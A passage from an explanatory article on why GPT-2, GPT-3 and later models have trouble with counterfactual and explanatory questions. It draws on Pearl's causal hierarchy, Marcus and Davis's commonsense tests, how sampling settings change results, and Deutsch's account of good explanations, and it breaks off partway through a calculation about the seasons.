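# Why language models trained on text struggle with counterfactual and explanatory questions: GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors

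## What-if questions, explanations and models that predict text

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of human writing to predict how a text continues. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and the far larger GPT-3 in 2020. Both could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, but they gave poor answers to some questions that most adults would find easy. Many of these were what-if questions, which ask what would follow from a stated change, whether or not anyone has ever made it.

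In December 2020, Daniel Elton's *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* gave three examples of what-if questions: what would happen if someone emptied a bottle of bleach into a car's fuel tank, if the United States ended all trade with France tomorrow, or if you diluted hot sauce tenfold, ten times in a row. Elton, who then worked on medical imaging at the US National Institutes of Health, reported that GPT-2 was very bad at such questions and that GPT-3 did much better but still made mistakes. Elton also argued that answering them requires something that fitting a model to data cannot supply.

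The hot sauce is the easiest of the three to check, because it comes down to arithmetic. The Scoville scale rates the heat of peppers, roughly, by how many times one must dilute an extract before tasters stop noticing it. Take a sauce that rates 2,500. Ten tenfold dilutions thin it by a factor of 10^10:

2,500 ÷ 10^10 = 2.5 × 10^-7 Scoville units

Tasters stop tasting the heat at around one unit, so they can't detect it after the fourth dilution, at 0.25 units. The remaining six dilutions make no difference to the taste, and the result is practically water.

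It is not quite pure water, though. Capsaicin, the substance that makes peppers hot, rates 16 million units when pure, so a sauce at 2,500 units is about 0.016% capsaicin by weight. A five-gram teaspoon of it holds 0.00078 grams. One mole of capsaicin weighs 305 grams and contains 6 × 10^23 molecules, which gives

0.00078 ÷ 305 × 6 × 10^23 ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 molecules before dilution

1.5 × 10^18 ÷ 10^10 ≈ 1.5 × 10^8 molecules after it

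A teaspoon of the final liquid therefore still has about 150 million molecules of capsaicin in it, and nobody could taste them.

Homeopaths also prepare some of their remedies by repeated tenfold dilution, and a standard objection is that many of the finished remedies contain not one molecule of the original substance. Someone who had read a lot about homeopathy might say the same of the hot sauce after ten dilutions, but they would be wrong, because it takes about nineteen before a teaspoon will probably contain no capsaicin. Theirs would be a recalled answer, one that repeats or lightly adapts something already written. The calculation above is a worked-out answer, derived from the premises of the question. Both may read equally well, and much of the dispute over language models is about how to tell them apart.

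Elton's other two questions call for more theory and less arithmetic. Household bleach is mostly water, which is heavier than petrol and does not mix with it. The bleach would sink to the bottom of the tank, where the fuel pump draws, and the engine would receive a liquid that does not burn. The car would stall or refuse to start, and the bleach would corrode metal parts of the fuel system. Working this out takes a little chemistry and some idea of how a car takes in fuel, but drivers have quite possibly made this mistake and described it online, so a model's training text could have contained the answer. The trade question requires an account of who buys what from whom, how fast buyers can find other suppliers, and how governments respond. France belongs to the European Union, which sets trade policy for all its members, so a good answer would have to consider the whole Union. That case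 has never occurred, and competent economists would disagree about the size of the damage.

### Rules of thumb and explanatory theories

Elton illustrates what these questions have in common by describing a person who knows nothing about how the human body works but keeps a long list of remedies, such as aspirin for a headache, ibuprofen if aspirin fails, and plenty of water for a cold. These are rules of thumb, drawn from experience without any explanation of why they hold. The person might treat a fair number of patients successfully, but if asked why aspirin works, they could only point to the many times it has worked before.

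An explanatory theory describes how something works and lets people predict what would happen in cases they haven't observed. Aspirin blocks an enzyme that the body uses to make prostaglandins, which make nerve endings more sensitive to pain. Ibuprofen blocks the same enzyme, so it is reasonable to try next. The enzyme also helps blood clot. Anyone who knows this can predict that a patient who takes aspirin will bleed longer from a cut, which they could not have predicted from the list of remedies.

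The aspirin rule applies to tomorrow's headache, which nobody has seen, so Elton's claim that explanatory theories are "required whenever trying to predict something you haven't seen before" is too strong if taken literally. But someone who knows only the rule doesn't know where it stops working, or why. Elton takes the standard for a good theory from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that if you change its parts, it no longer explains what it did. The study of cause and effect offers another way to draw this distinction, with the advantage that it can be quantified.

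### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three kinds. Association questions are about what goes with what, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Intervention questions are about what happens if somebody changes something, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took. Pearl ranks them in that order because questions of a higher kind can't be answered with information of a lower kind alone, however much of it there is. For instance, records of past sales are not enough to determine what would happen if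 a shop doubled its prices, since customers may react in ways the records never captured.

A small example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose half the days in a town are sunny. On a sunny day, 90% of people wear shorts and 80% eat an ice cream. On a dull day, 10% wear shorts and 20% eat an ice cream. The sun causes both habits, and wearing shorts has no effect on whether someone eats an ice cream.

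Start with association. A visitor sees a photograph of one of the townspeople, taken indoors, wearing shorts. How likely is it that this person ate an ice cream that day? The shorts are evidence about the weather. Overall, half of all people wear shorts (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), and nine in ten of those are out on a sunny day, so

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The same reasoning gives 0.26 for a person photographed in trousers. Counting shorts would therefore help an ice-cream seller who could see only people's legs to predict sales.

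Now suppose the seller, impressed by this, hands out shorts and gets everyone in town to wear them whatever the weather. Pearl writes such an intervention with the symbol *do*. The shorts have stopped carrying any news about the sky, so the chance of sun is back at one half:

P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

If the seller had got everyone into trousers instead, the figure would also be 0.5, so the campaign sells no extra ice cream. Pearl's general formula for a case like this takes the chance of the outcome in each kind of weather and weights it by how common that weather is in general, whereas the association weights it by how common that weather is among people in shorts. Choosing between the two weightings requires knowing that the sun is a cause of both habits and that shorts don't affect appetite, which the visitor can't learn from the photographs.

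The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the thing changed. In its example, low air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm, so pushing the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. But an experimenter who checked the pressure first and set the needle to match would still find that the needle and the storm went together. The seller who gave out shorts only on hot days would make the same mistake. Medical trials have a related problem, since patients may recover because someone gave them a pill, even when the drug in it does nothing.

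The counterfactual is about one person. A woman walks past in shorts, eating an ice cream. Would she have eaten it if she had not been wearing shorts? *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step procedure for answering this. It starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable is produced by its causes and by unobserved factors. In this example, one equation makes shorts depend on the weather and on a person's taste in clothes that day, and another makes ice cream depend on the weather and on appetite.

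1. Infer the hidden facts from what happened (Pearl's name for this is abduction). Given both shorts and ice cream, the chance that the day is sunny is 0.36 ÷ 0.37, or about 97%. More to the point, whatever the weather was, the woman's appetite was such that she ate an ice cream in it.
2. Make the change (action). Strike out the equation for shorts and put "no shorts" in its place. Leave the weather and her appetite exactly as they were.
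3. Predict the outcome (prediction). The equation for ice cream does not mention shorts, so it gives the same result as before.

Within the model, she would certainly have eaten the ice cream. So the chance that someone not wearing shorts eats an ice cream is 0.26 for a stranger seen in trousers, 0.5 for somebody the seller talked into wearing trousers, and 1 for this woman had she put on trousers that morning. The three questions can sound almost alike in English, but answering one in place of another would give a badly wrong result.

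Answering a counterfactual question takes more than knowing the effects of an intervention. *What is a counterfactual*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of Mary, who bets on a die and wins if her number is within one of the roll. She plays 2 and loses, so the die must have shown 4, 5 or 6. Had she played 4, she would have won on two of those three rolls, a chance of 2/3. But suppose the dealer switches hands depending on the number the player picks. Then a bet on 4 would have meant a fresh roll, the old result would be irrelevant, and her chance would have been 1/2. No experiment could tell the two dealers apart, because over thousands of games every number wins equally often with either of them. To answer the question about Mary's lost game, one has to know how the game produces its rolls.

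Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many tests phrased as counterfactuals leave nothing hidden, so the solver can skip the first step, inferring the hidden value, and work a fresh problem. They instead use short computer programs, one of which draws a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. If the input x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise; if x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the input was 20 and the program returned 100. An r below 5 would have given 22, 23 or 24, so r was 5, and with an input of 10 the program would have returned −5. If the test stated at the start that r was 5, the solver would not need to infer it, and only an intervention would remain.

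By this standard, Elton's three questions are all about interventions, because none of them requires reconstructing the hidden circumstances of a past event. The bleach question would become a counterfactual if a mechanic asked whether a particular car that broke down yesterday with bleach in its tank would have broken down without the bleach.

### What-if questions as the test of an explanation

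In the philosopher James Woodward's account, explaining something means being able to say how it would have been different had its causes been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* calls questions about such differences "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" and gives the example of a long straight wire with an even electric charge. A physicist can derive the strength of the field around the wire from its shape, its charge and Coulomb's law, which relates force to charge and distance. The physicist can also use the law to work out what the field would be if the wire were bent into a loop or flattened into a plate. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Similarly, taking birth-control pills does not explain why a man failed to become pregnant, because he would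 not have become pregnant without them.

The hot-sauce calculation passes this test because the same few lines of arithmetic give the new answer if there are four or nineteen dilutions instead of ten, or if the sauce is a hundred times as hot. A recalled remark about homeopathy gives the same answer however many dilutions there are.

On Woodward's account, the boundary between a rule of thumb and an explanatory theory is less sharp than Elton makes it, because generalisations differ in how wide a range of changes they hold over. Hooke's law, by which the pull of a spring is proportional to its stretch, holds until the spring is overstretched. Newton's law of gravity holds over an enormous range and fails only where the effects of general relativity become important. "Aspirin relieves headaches" also holds under some interventions, since one can give aspirin to a new patient and expect relief,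 so it has a little explanatory force. What Elton calls an explanatory theory is much further along the same scale. This picture is more useful for judging a language model, because a tester can change the premises of a question gradually and see where the answers go wrong.

### How a language model learns and answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model takes in the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The adjustment is meant to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program repeats this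 over billions of passages, and nobody marks the statements in them as true or false.

What a model learns from such training about the town with the ice creams depends on what people there wrote down. If the text consisted of diaries that mentioned clothes and snacks but never the weather, a well-trained model would put the chance of ice cream after "shorts" at 0.74. That prediction would be exactly right for the diaries but useless as advice to the seller. Real writing also contains sentences such as "it was so hot that I dug out my shorts and queued for an ice cream", and statistics textbooks that warn against the seller's error. How far such text makes up for the limits of text like the diaries is one of the main disagreements about language models.

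The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Elton compares this with an estimate that a child hears about 100 million words by the age of ten, which is about 3,000 times less. GPT-3 therefore did not lack examples of people using language.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were base models, trained only to predict text. A base model has no built-in notion of a question that it should answer. It simply continues the prompt, the opening text that the user supplies. To get answers from GPT-3, people therefore wrote prompts that looked like the start of a document in which answers would naturally follow. For *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the tester wrote a few sample questions with their answers, added a new question, and let the model continue in the same format. The podcast Clearer Thinking began its prompt for an interview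 with GPT-3 by telling the model that GPT-3 was "amazingly intelligent" and gave thoughtful answers. A text that begins that way is more likely to continue with good answers than with bad ones.

A wrong answer from a base model is ambiguous, since the model may still be able to produce the right one. In the LessWrong discussion *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, one participant described a made-up conversation in which GPT-3 had Stephen Hawking get a question about plates wrong. The model then wrote the other speaker's next line, which corrected Hawking and gave the right answer. Another participant compared the model's task to predicting a page torn out of *What If?*, Randall Munroe's book of answers to absurd hypothetical questions. One simple strategy is to reuse nouns and verbs from the other pages, which would do better than nothing without using any physics.

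A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different, even contradictory, answers, unless the operator sets the program to always take the most probable token. A single reply, right or wrong, is weak evidence of what the model does in general, so a careful tester asks the same question many times and reports how often the answer is right.

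Most people have never used a base model, which simply continues the text it is given. The assistants that became popular from late 2022, beginning with ChatGPT, are instruction-tuned models. Developers take a base model and train it further on answers people have written and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it responds to requests. From 2024 developers added reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct results. This method works most directly where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or computer code, and is much harder to apply to questions about, for example, trade between the United States and France. Objections based on the limits of next-word prediction therefore apply fully to GPT-2 and the original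 2020 GPT-3, but only partly to reasoning models, which have also learned from whether their answers were right.

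## What GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered, and what their successors answered

Elton judges the two models from other people's tests and gives no answer from either model to the questions about bleach, trade with France or hot sauce. Elton cites an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for GPT-2 and a July 2020 blog post by A. Vance, *Fun with GPT-3*, for GPT-3. Many of the best-known tests of 2020 were informal trials like Marcus's, in which somebody typed in the start of a story and judged what came back. Other people later gave the same prompts to newer models, so the answers to some of them can be compared over three years.

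### Trophies, cookies and lost keys

In January 2020 Marcus published his prompts in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. He began with what GPT-2 did well. It wrote fluently and stayed on topic, and it completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". It also gave Italian for Rome and Portuguese for Rio de Janeiro.

Marcus then asked GPT-2 to keep track of simple events. When told that two trophies were on a table and someone added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When told that someone put one cookie on each of four plates, it counted 24 cookies. Scott Alexander's *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) quotes more of Marcus's prompts. In one, the narrator leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and GPT-2 wrote that the keys were now on "that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". In another, a water bottle breaks and all the water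 runs out, and GPT-2 wrote that this left "6-8 drops of beer".

Marcus also tried the language prompt with other places. GPT-2 reliably named a language, but often the wrong one. It gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg, though it correctly gave Spanish for Figueres. Marcus chose these places because less had presumably been written about them, although Hamburg, a city of nearly two million, is an odd choice for that. When he reworded the question to be about a man from Delphi and mentioned that Delphi is in Greece, three runs gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

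Marcus's essay gives one overall score, about 20.6% for GPT-2 on a pilot benchmark he had presented the month before. He gives no score for people or for random guessing, so it is hard to know how bad that is. He concludes more broadly that predicting words is not the same as understanding them.

Marcus picked prompts that made GPT-2 look foolish, and others selected its better answers. *The Economist* had recently published an interview with GPT-2 and, according to Marcus, discarded four less coherent or less funny answers for each one it printed.

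### GPT-3 and the fatal grape juice

When GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, OpenAI did not give Marcus access, so he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote prompts for a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, to run. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 runs, which cover about 80 different prompts. Marcus and Davis marked 71 runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

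In the best-known example, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis (2020) gave this as their first example in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an *MIT Technology Review* article, and pointed out that shops sell a cranberry and grape drink.

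The other versions of this prompt, which replaced the grape juice with bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, are more informative. In GPT-3's most probable continuation of each, the drinker ended up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis counted all three as successes. But if GPT-3 wrote much the same ending for bleach and for grape juice, the ending can't have depended much on the liquid. Marcus and Davis explain the death in the grape juice version by saying that such phrases often follow lines like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it", which would explain the three successes just as well.

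GPT-3 could also get the grape juice question right. Marcus and Davis gave it a preamble explaining that some of the actions it was about to read had serious consequences while others were perfectly fine. Offered a choice between "dangerous mixture" and "safe mixture", it chose "safe". They expected defenders of GPT-3 to say that the model had the knowledge all along, and replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. That is enough to make the model unreliable for advice. Still, one correct choice between two options is weak evidence of what GPT-3 had learned. The evidence would be stronger if GPT-3 had also chosen "dangerous" for bleach after the same preamble, but the article doesn't report that test.

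Marcus and Davis call their own totals "essentially meaningless" because of how they chose the prompts. They first tried candidates on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt the game answered reasonably, without recording how many. If the game and GPT-3 had behaved identically, all 157 runs would have failed. Nearly half succeeded, so the version of the model, its settings or chance made a large difference.

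According to *GPT-3 Gems* (2020), a LessWrong collection of GPT-3's writing, the "Custom" mode of the game AI Dungeon used GPT-2 for its first reply in August 2020. If Marcus and Davis used that mode and looked only at the first reply, they were selecting prompts that GPT-2 failed.

Critics also objected to how Marcus and Davis marked the answers. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 continued that the diner had to ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but someone who has just tried to use eyeglasses might. In another prompt, a cat gives up waiting for a mouse and eats cat food, and GPT-3 then began a new story about a pig. They counted this as a non sequitur, but a program that continues documents will sometimes move on to the next item in a list of short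 stories. Other marks are hard to dispute. When rain had soaked a sack of flour, GPT-3 suggested drying it with a fan, which would not make the flour usable.

### How much the settings mattered

Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice. One run was at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token, and the other was at temperature 0.7 with two other adjustments, one of which discourages repetition. At temperatures above 0, the program raises each token's probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At 0.7, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two tokens become 64% and 36%. The program therefore still often picks the less likely token, and a fifty-word continuation involves many such choices.

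GPT-3 succeeded on 17 of the 27 prompts about physical objects and time at temperature 0, but on only 5 of 26 with sampling (one prompt had no second run). It succeeded on all five prompts about time at temperature 0 and on none of them with sampling. One of these five mentions a photograph that shows Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, together with Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the photograph was a fake. With sampling, it wrote that the picture "shows a meeting of dead artists" and then went off topic, writing about the spirit of the season.

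The *MIT Technology Review* article does not give the settings, and for at least two of its six examples GPT-3 had succeeded in the other run. In one example, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 responds by sawing the door in half. With sampling, GPT-3 had the host take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, "a bad idea because it kept falling on the floor", and the text moves on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At temperature 0, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also marked as a success. The article linked to the full list, where readers could check this. GPT-3 failed the grape juice example in all four of its runs.

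Some failures did not depend on the settings. Four of the prompts put an astronaut on the Moon in 2075 during an eclipse on Earth and ask what she sees when she looks towards the Earth. During a solar eclipse the Moon passes between the Sun and the Earth, so from the near side of the Moon she would see the Moon's shadow crossing a fully lit Earth. During a lunar eclipse she would see the Earth cover the Sun, with a bright ring around it where the atmosphere bends the light. From the far side she could never see the Earth. GPT-3 got all eight runs wrong. In one, it had the astronaut see "the Moon blocking the Sun" while she was standing on the Moon. People on Earth see this during a solar eclipse and have often described it, but few have written about an eclipse seen from the Moon, so a model has to work out the answer from the geometry.

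*Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* describes a search for facts that nobody would have bothered to write down. GPT-3 correctly answered that an elephant and a toaster are each heavier than a mouse, but then answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Each time, it chose the object that the question named second, so even the two right answers may have had nothing to do with weight.

### A bullet when gravity stops

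Some testers tried to see how well GPT-3 could answer new questions. In the summer of 2020, a forum user asked a Stephen Hawking character in AI Dungeon about a bullet fired straight up, with no air resistance, in a world where gravity stops after a set time. The game took its first reply from GPT-2, but the user asked other physics questions first, so this probably did not affect the answers about the bullet.

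The right answer depends on whether the bullet is still rising when gravity stops. A bullet fired at *v* metres per second loses 9.8 m/s every second, so it stops rising after *v* ÷ 9.8 seconds, which is about 92 seconds for a rifle bullet at 900 m/s. If gravity stops before then, the bullet keeps rising forever. If gravity stops later, the bullet has either landed or is already falling and will reach the ground.

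When gravity lasted three seconds, the character correctly answered that the bullet would never come back. He gave the same answer when gravity lasted five minutes, which is wrong for any ordinary gun, since the bullet would need a speed of 2,940 m/s to still be rising when gravity stopped. The interviewer told him he was wrong and asked again, and he answered that the bullet would fall. That correction proves little, because the interviewer had already ruled out the only other possible answer.

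The interviewer then asked how long gravity would have to last for the bullet to fall back. Hawking said about two minutes, which is right for a bullet fired at 1,176 m/s, faster than most rifles fire but not absurd. This is the most impressive answer in the interview, because the number had not appeared in the conversation. He also answered correctly that after two minutes and one second the bullet would fall. But when asked about three minutes of gravity, he replied that the bullet would never come back, which contradicts his two-minute figure. GPT-3 may have been producing a plausible figure and then a plausible fate for the bullet without connecting the two.

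Other interviews by the same user were just as uneven. GPT-3 answered sensibly that bright pink giraffes would have trouble hiding from predators. When asked how many birthday cakes a 25-year-old had received, at two a year with one stolen, it answered 586, then 585, and never gave the correct answer, 49, despite repeated attempts. The user judged about 30% of the replies to a question about a man pretending to read a French book to be decent. Readers who see only the best replies would think much more highly of the model than the user who generated them.

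Someone later put the gravity question to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was released in 2023 and ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3. With the bullet's speed set at 1,500 m/s and gravity lasting five minutes, the chatbot correctly calculated that the bullet would peak after 153 seconds and land after 306, so it would be 9,000 metres up and falling when gravity ended at 300 seconds. It then gave the speed at that point as 14,400 m/s instead of 1,440 and concluded that the bullet would fall forever, though it would have hit the ground about six seconds later. Unlike GPT-3, Bing wrote out a derivation, so a reader can find the line where it went wrong.

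### Did OpenAI patch the answers?

*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes the economist Gary Smith's suspicion that OpenAI was correcting GPT-3's published mistakes by hand. In January 2022 he had asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The answers included "No, it is not safe", "Yes", and "That depends. Do you have a TV?" When he asked twice more in March, both answers advised against it. The answers to some of Marcus and Davis's prompts had improved too. In the new answers, the cigarette made the lemonade taste worse, and the host with the wide table served dinner in the dining room.

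On 18 March Smith got evasive replies from GPT-3 to several new questions, such as whether a quarterback should lie down before throwing a football. A day later it answered the same questions plainly and correctly. Smith had read that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to label data, and he concluded that they were rewriting the answers overnight.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers", and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. The contractors had written examples and ranked answers for InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The post's author never established exactly what had changed. A switch to InstructGPT between January and March would explain why the later answers were calmer, but it would not explain changes from one day to the next.

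Randomness could. A commenter put one of Smith's questions, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, to GPT-3 four times. Three answers favoured the match and one allowed either. Suppose GPT-3 answered each of Smith's questions well three times in four. Smith reports five questions that got an evasive reply one day and a good one the next. The chance that five repeats would all go well is

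0.75^5 ≈ 0.24

or about one in four, with no patching at all. It is higher still if he mainly wrote down the questions that changed. Four tries at one question give only a rough idea of the rate, but Smith would have needed to ask each question many times on both days to show that anything had happened overnight.

### The same prompts in June 2022

Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, set out to show that larger models would solve the problems Marcus kept finding. He gave the newest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. By his count, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. It correctly counted three trophies and four cookies and gave Greek as the language of people from Mykonos, but it still gave a third of a litre as the amount left in a bottle that had lost all its water.

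Rewording the prompts helped. In one prompt, the narrator had left some keys in the pub, but GPT-3 first placed them in a purse. When Alexander recast the prompt as a question and answer, GPT-3 correctly placed them on the table in the bar. He argued that the original wording, "My keys are now", suggests that the keys have moved, which is a reasonable reading. He also tried a similar example alongside each prompt to check that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples, and was satisfied that it hadn't.

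He then retried six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in the *MIT Technology Review* article. GPT-3 now got four right: the grape juice, the wide table, the cigarette, and a question about clothes left at the dry cleaner's. He gave half a mark for the prompt about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, because GPT-3 now wrote that this was improper but that the judge might be lenient. The sixth prompt comes from a 1972 doctoral thesis. Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, and the intended ending is that Jack will make Janet take it back. GPT-3 instead wrote, "He will like a bottom."

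Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who reruns only the failures can detect improvement but not decline. In 2020 GPT-3 had succeeded in 45% of runs. If every prompt had that chance each time and the model had not changed, Alexander would still have got four or more of his six right about a quarter of the time. The real chance of that was probably lower, because a prompt that failed once is likely to be one of the harder ones. But GPT-3 had already answered the table and cigarette prompts correctly in 2020, in runs that the article left out. The grape juice prompt, which GPT-3 had failed four times out of four, is better evidence that something improved.

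Davis and Marcus reran all 80 prompts on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, at a temperature of 0.7, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. They found the answers less bizarre and less varied from run to run, but under strict marking they saw only a slight improvement, from 45% to 50%. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size, since the standard error on the difference is about seven percentage points.

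GPT-3's successor got some questions wrong that GPT-3 had answered correctly. In one prompt, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 answered seven in 2020, but its successor answered five. The table below compares answers to some of the other prompts, with the marks that Marcus and Davis gave.

| Prompt | August 2020, most probable tokens | August 2020, with sampling | June 2022, with sampling |
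|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach in cranberry juice | Drinker in hospital (success) | "It tastes OK" (flawed) | Drinker tastes it and spits it out (success) |
| Suntan lotion in cranberry juice | Drinker in hospital (success) | Tastes "kind of funny" (flawed) | No effect on smell or taste (failure) |
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | Drinker dead (failure) | A brother looks alarmed (failure) | Not great, but "probably" fine (flawed) |
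| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half (failure) | Take the table apart (success) | Turn the table sideways (success) |
| Photograph of Klimt with Warhol | A fake (success) | A meeting of dead artists (failure) | Taken no earlier than 1928 (failure) |
| Walker passes the bridge at Newport and reaches Gloucester | Has gone too far (success) | Turns back (success) | Should carry on north (failure) |
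| Solar eclipse seen from the near side of the Moon | The Moon blocks the Sun (failure) | The Sun's corona (failure) | A black disk in place of the Sun (failure) |

The 45% for 2020 combines two settings, which hides part of the change. On the 27 prompts about physical objects or time, GPT-3 succeeded 17 times at temperature 0 and 5 times with sampling, and the 2022 version succeeded 12 times. The 2022 runs used sampling at the same temperature as the earlier sampling runs, so the comparison with 5 is fairer, and by that measure the model had improved a good deal. Davis and Marcus were still right that a newer version can get a prompt wrong that an older one got right, because nobody trains a model to preserve every earlier success.

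The 2022 version only half worked out the answer about the photograph. It used Warhol's birth to rule out any date before 1928, but ignored Klimt's death ten years earlier, which the prompt also gives. The two facts together make the photograph impossible. GPT-3 had called it a fake in 2020, but Marcus and Davis warned at the time against concluding that it had compared the two dates. A model could produce the word "fake" without comparing them, because the word is a likely continuation of a prompt that names two dates and then says "So the photograph".

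### GPT-4 and the limits of repeating a prompt

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Somebody soon gave it all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post, the nine that GPT-2 had failed and the six from the magazine article, and told it to complete each in fifty words or less. GPT-4 got every one right, so these prompts can't show whether any later model is better.

They also cannot show how GPT-4 arrived at its answers. Its training text ran mostly up to September 2021, by which time Marcus's essay and the magazine article had been on the web for a year or more. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training text contains test questions or their answers. The web mostly recorded the wrong answers to these questions, which might have limited the benefit to GPT-4, but Marcus and Davis had followed most of their examples with a comment that gave the right one. They explained, for example,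 that you could tip the table on its side or take off its legs, and that Jack "will make you take it back". A model that learned from the article could have learned these answers along with the failures.

A tester can reduce this doubt by changing the wording, and one person who tried a couple of reworded versions on GPT-4 reported that it did just as well. Hardly any of these testers repeated a prompt often enough to measure a success rate, and a success rate would still not show whether the answer depends on the premise. Testing that requires changing the premise, which the cranberry juice prompts did almost by accident. In the 2020 answers, the drinker went to hospital when the prompt mentioned bleach and died when it mentioned grape juice instead. In the 2022 answers, the drinker got a mouthful of bleach and a warning about throat burns, while the drink with grape juice would probably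 be fine. Suntan lotion still made no difference to the taste in 2022.

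## The view that predicting text cannot produce explanations

Elton and Marcus thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got such questions wrong because of how they had learned. The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors later made a similar case about ChatGPT, and Deutsch supplied much of the theory behind Elton's version. None of them sets the argument out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. To predict what will happen in a case unlike any on record, one needs an explanatory theory.
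2. Training on text fits a model to patterns in past cases.
3. Fitting patterns in past cases does not produce an explanatory theory.
4. So a model trained on text will fail when asked about cases unlike any on record.

If this argument is right, later models give better answers only because their training text covers more cases. The argument fails if any of its first three steps is false, or if "explanatory theory" has a more demanding meaning in step 3 than in step 1.

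### Why a new case needs an explanation

Deutsch (2011), in *The Reach of Explanations*, gives the example of a calendar. Before 2000 he had seen thousands of calendars, all showing years beginning with 19. Yet at midnight on 31 December 1999 he expected to see a 20, and he expected no calendar to show a 19 again for 17,000 years. Nobody had observed either thing, and someone who simply continued the pattern would have expected another 19. Physicists similarly predicted the first atomic explosion, and the conditions it required, before anyone had seen one.

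Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that theories are guesses. People make them by altering and combining older ideas, and then use observation to choose between them. On this view, even noticing that an event has happened again takes a theory. Only someone with some idea of what a sunrise is can know that a sunrise seen in a mirror is not a second one, or that the sun also rises on cloudy mornings.

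Guessing is easy, so Deutsch needs a way to tell good guesses from bad. His 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation* applies his hard-to-vary test to two explanations of the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone and releases her on condition that she returns every year. Whenever she goes back, her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth can be tested. If grief causes winter, winter should come everywhere at once, but Australia is warmest when Greece is coldest. A Greek who learned this could easily have repaired the story by saying that Demeter drives the heat from her surroundings into the other hemisphere. Deutsch also offers a rival version in which Persephone escaped and returns every spring to take revenge on Hades by cooling his realm, which pushes warm air up to the surface. This version accounts for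 the same seasons but contradicts much of the original.

The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis leans by about 23.4 degrees and keeps pointing the same way as the Earth goes round the Sun. This fixes how high the Sun stands at noon. For London, at 51.5 degrees north, the heights are

midsummer: 90 − 51.5 + 23.4 = 61.9 degrees

midwinter: 90 − 51.5 − 23.4 = 15.1 degrees

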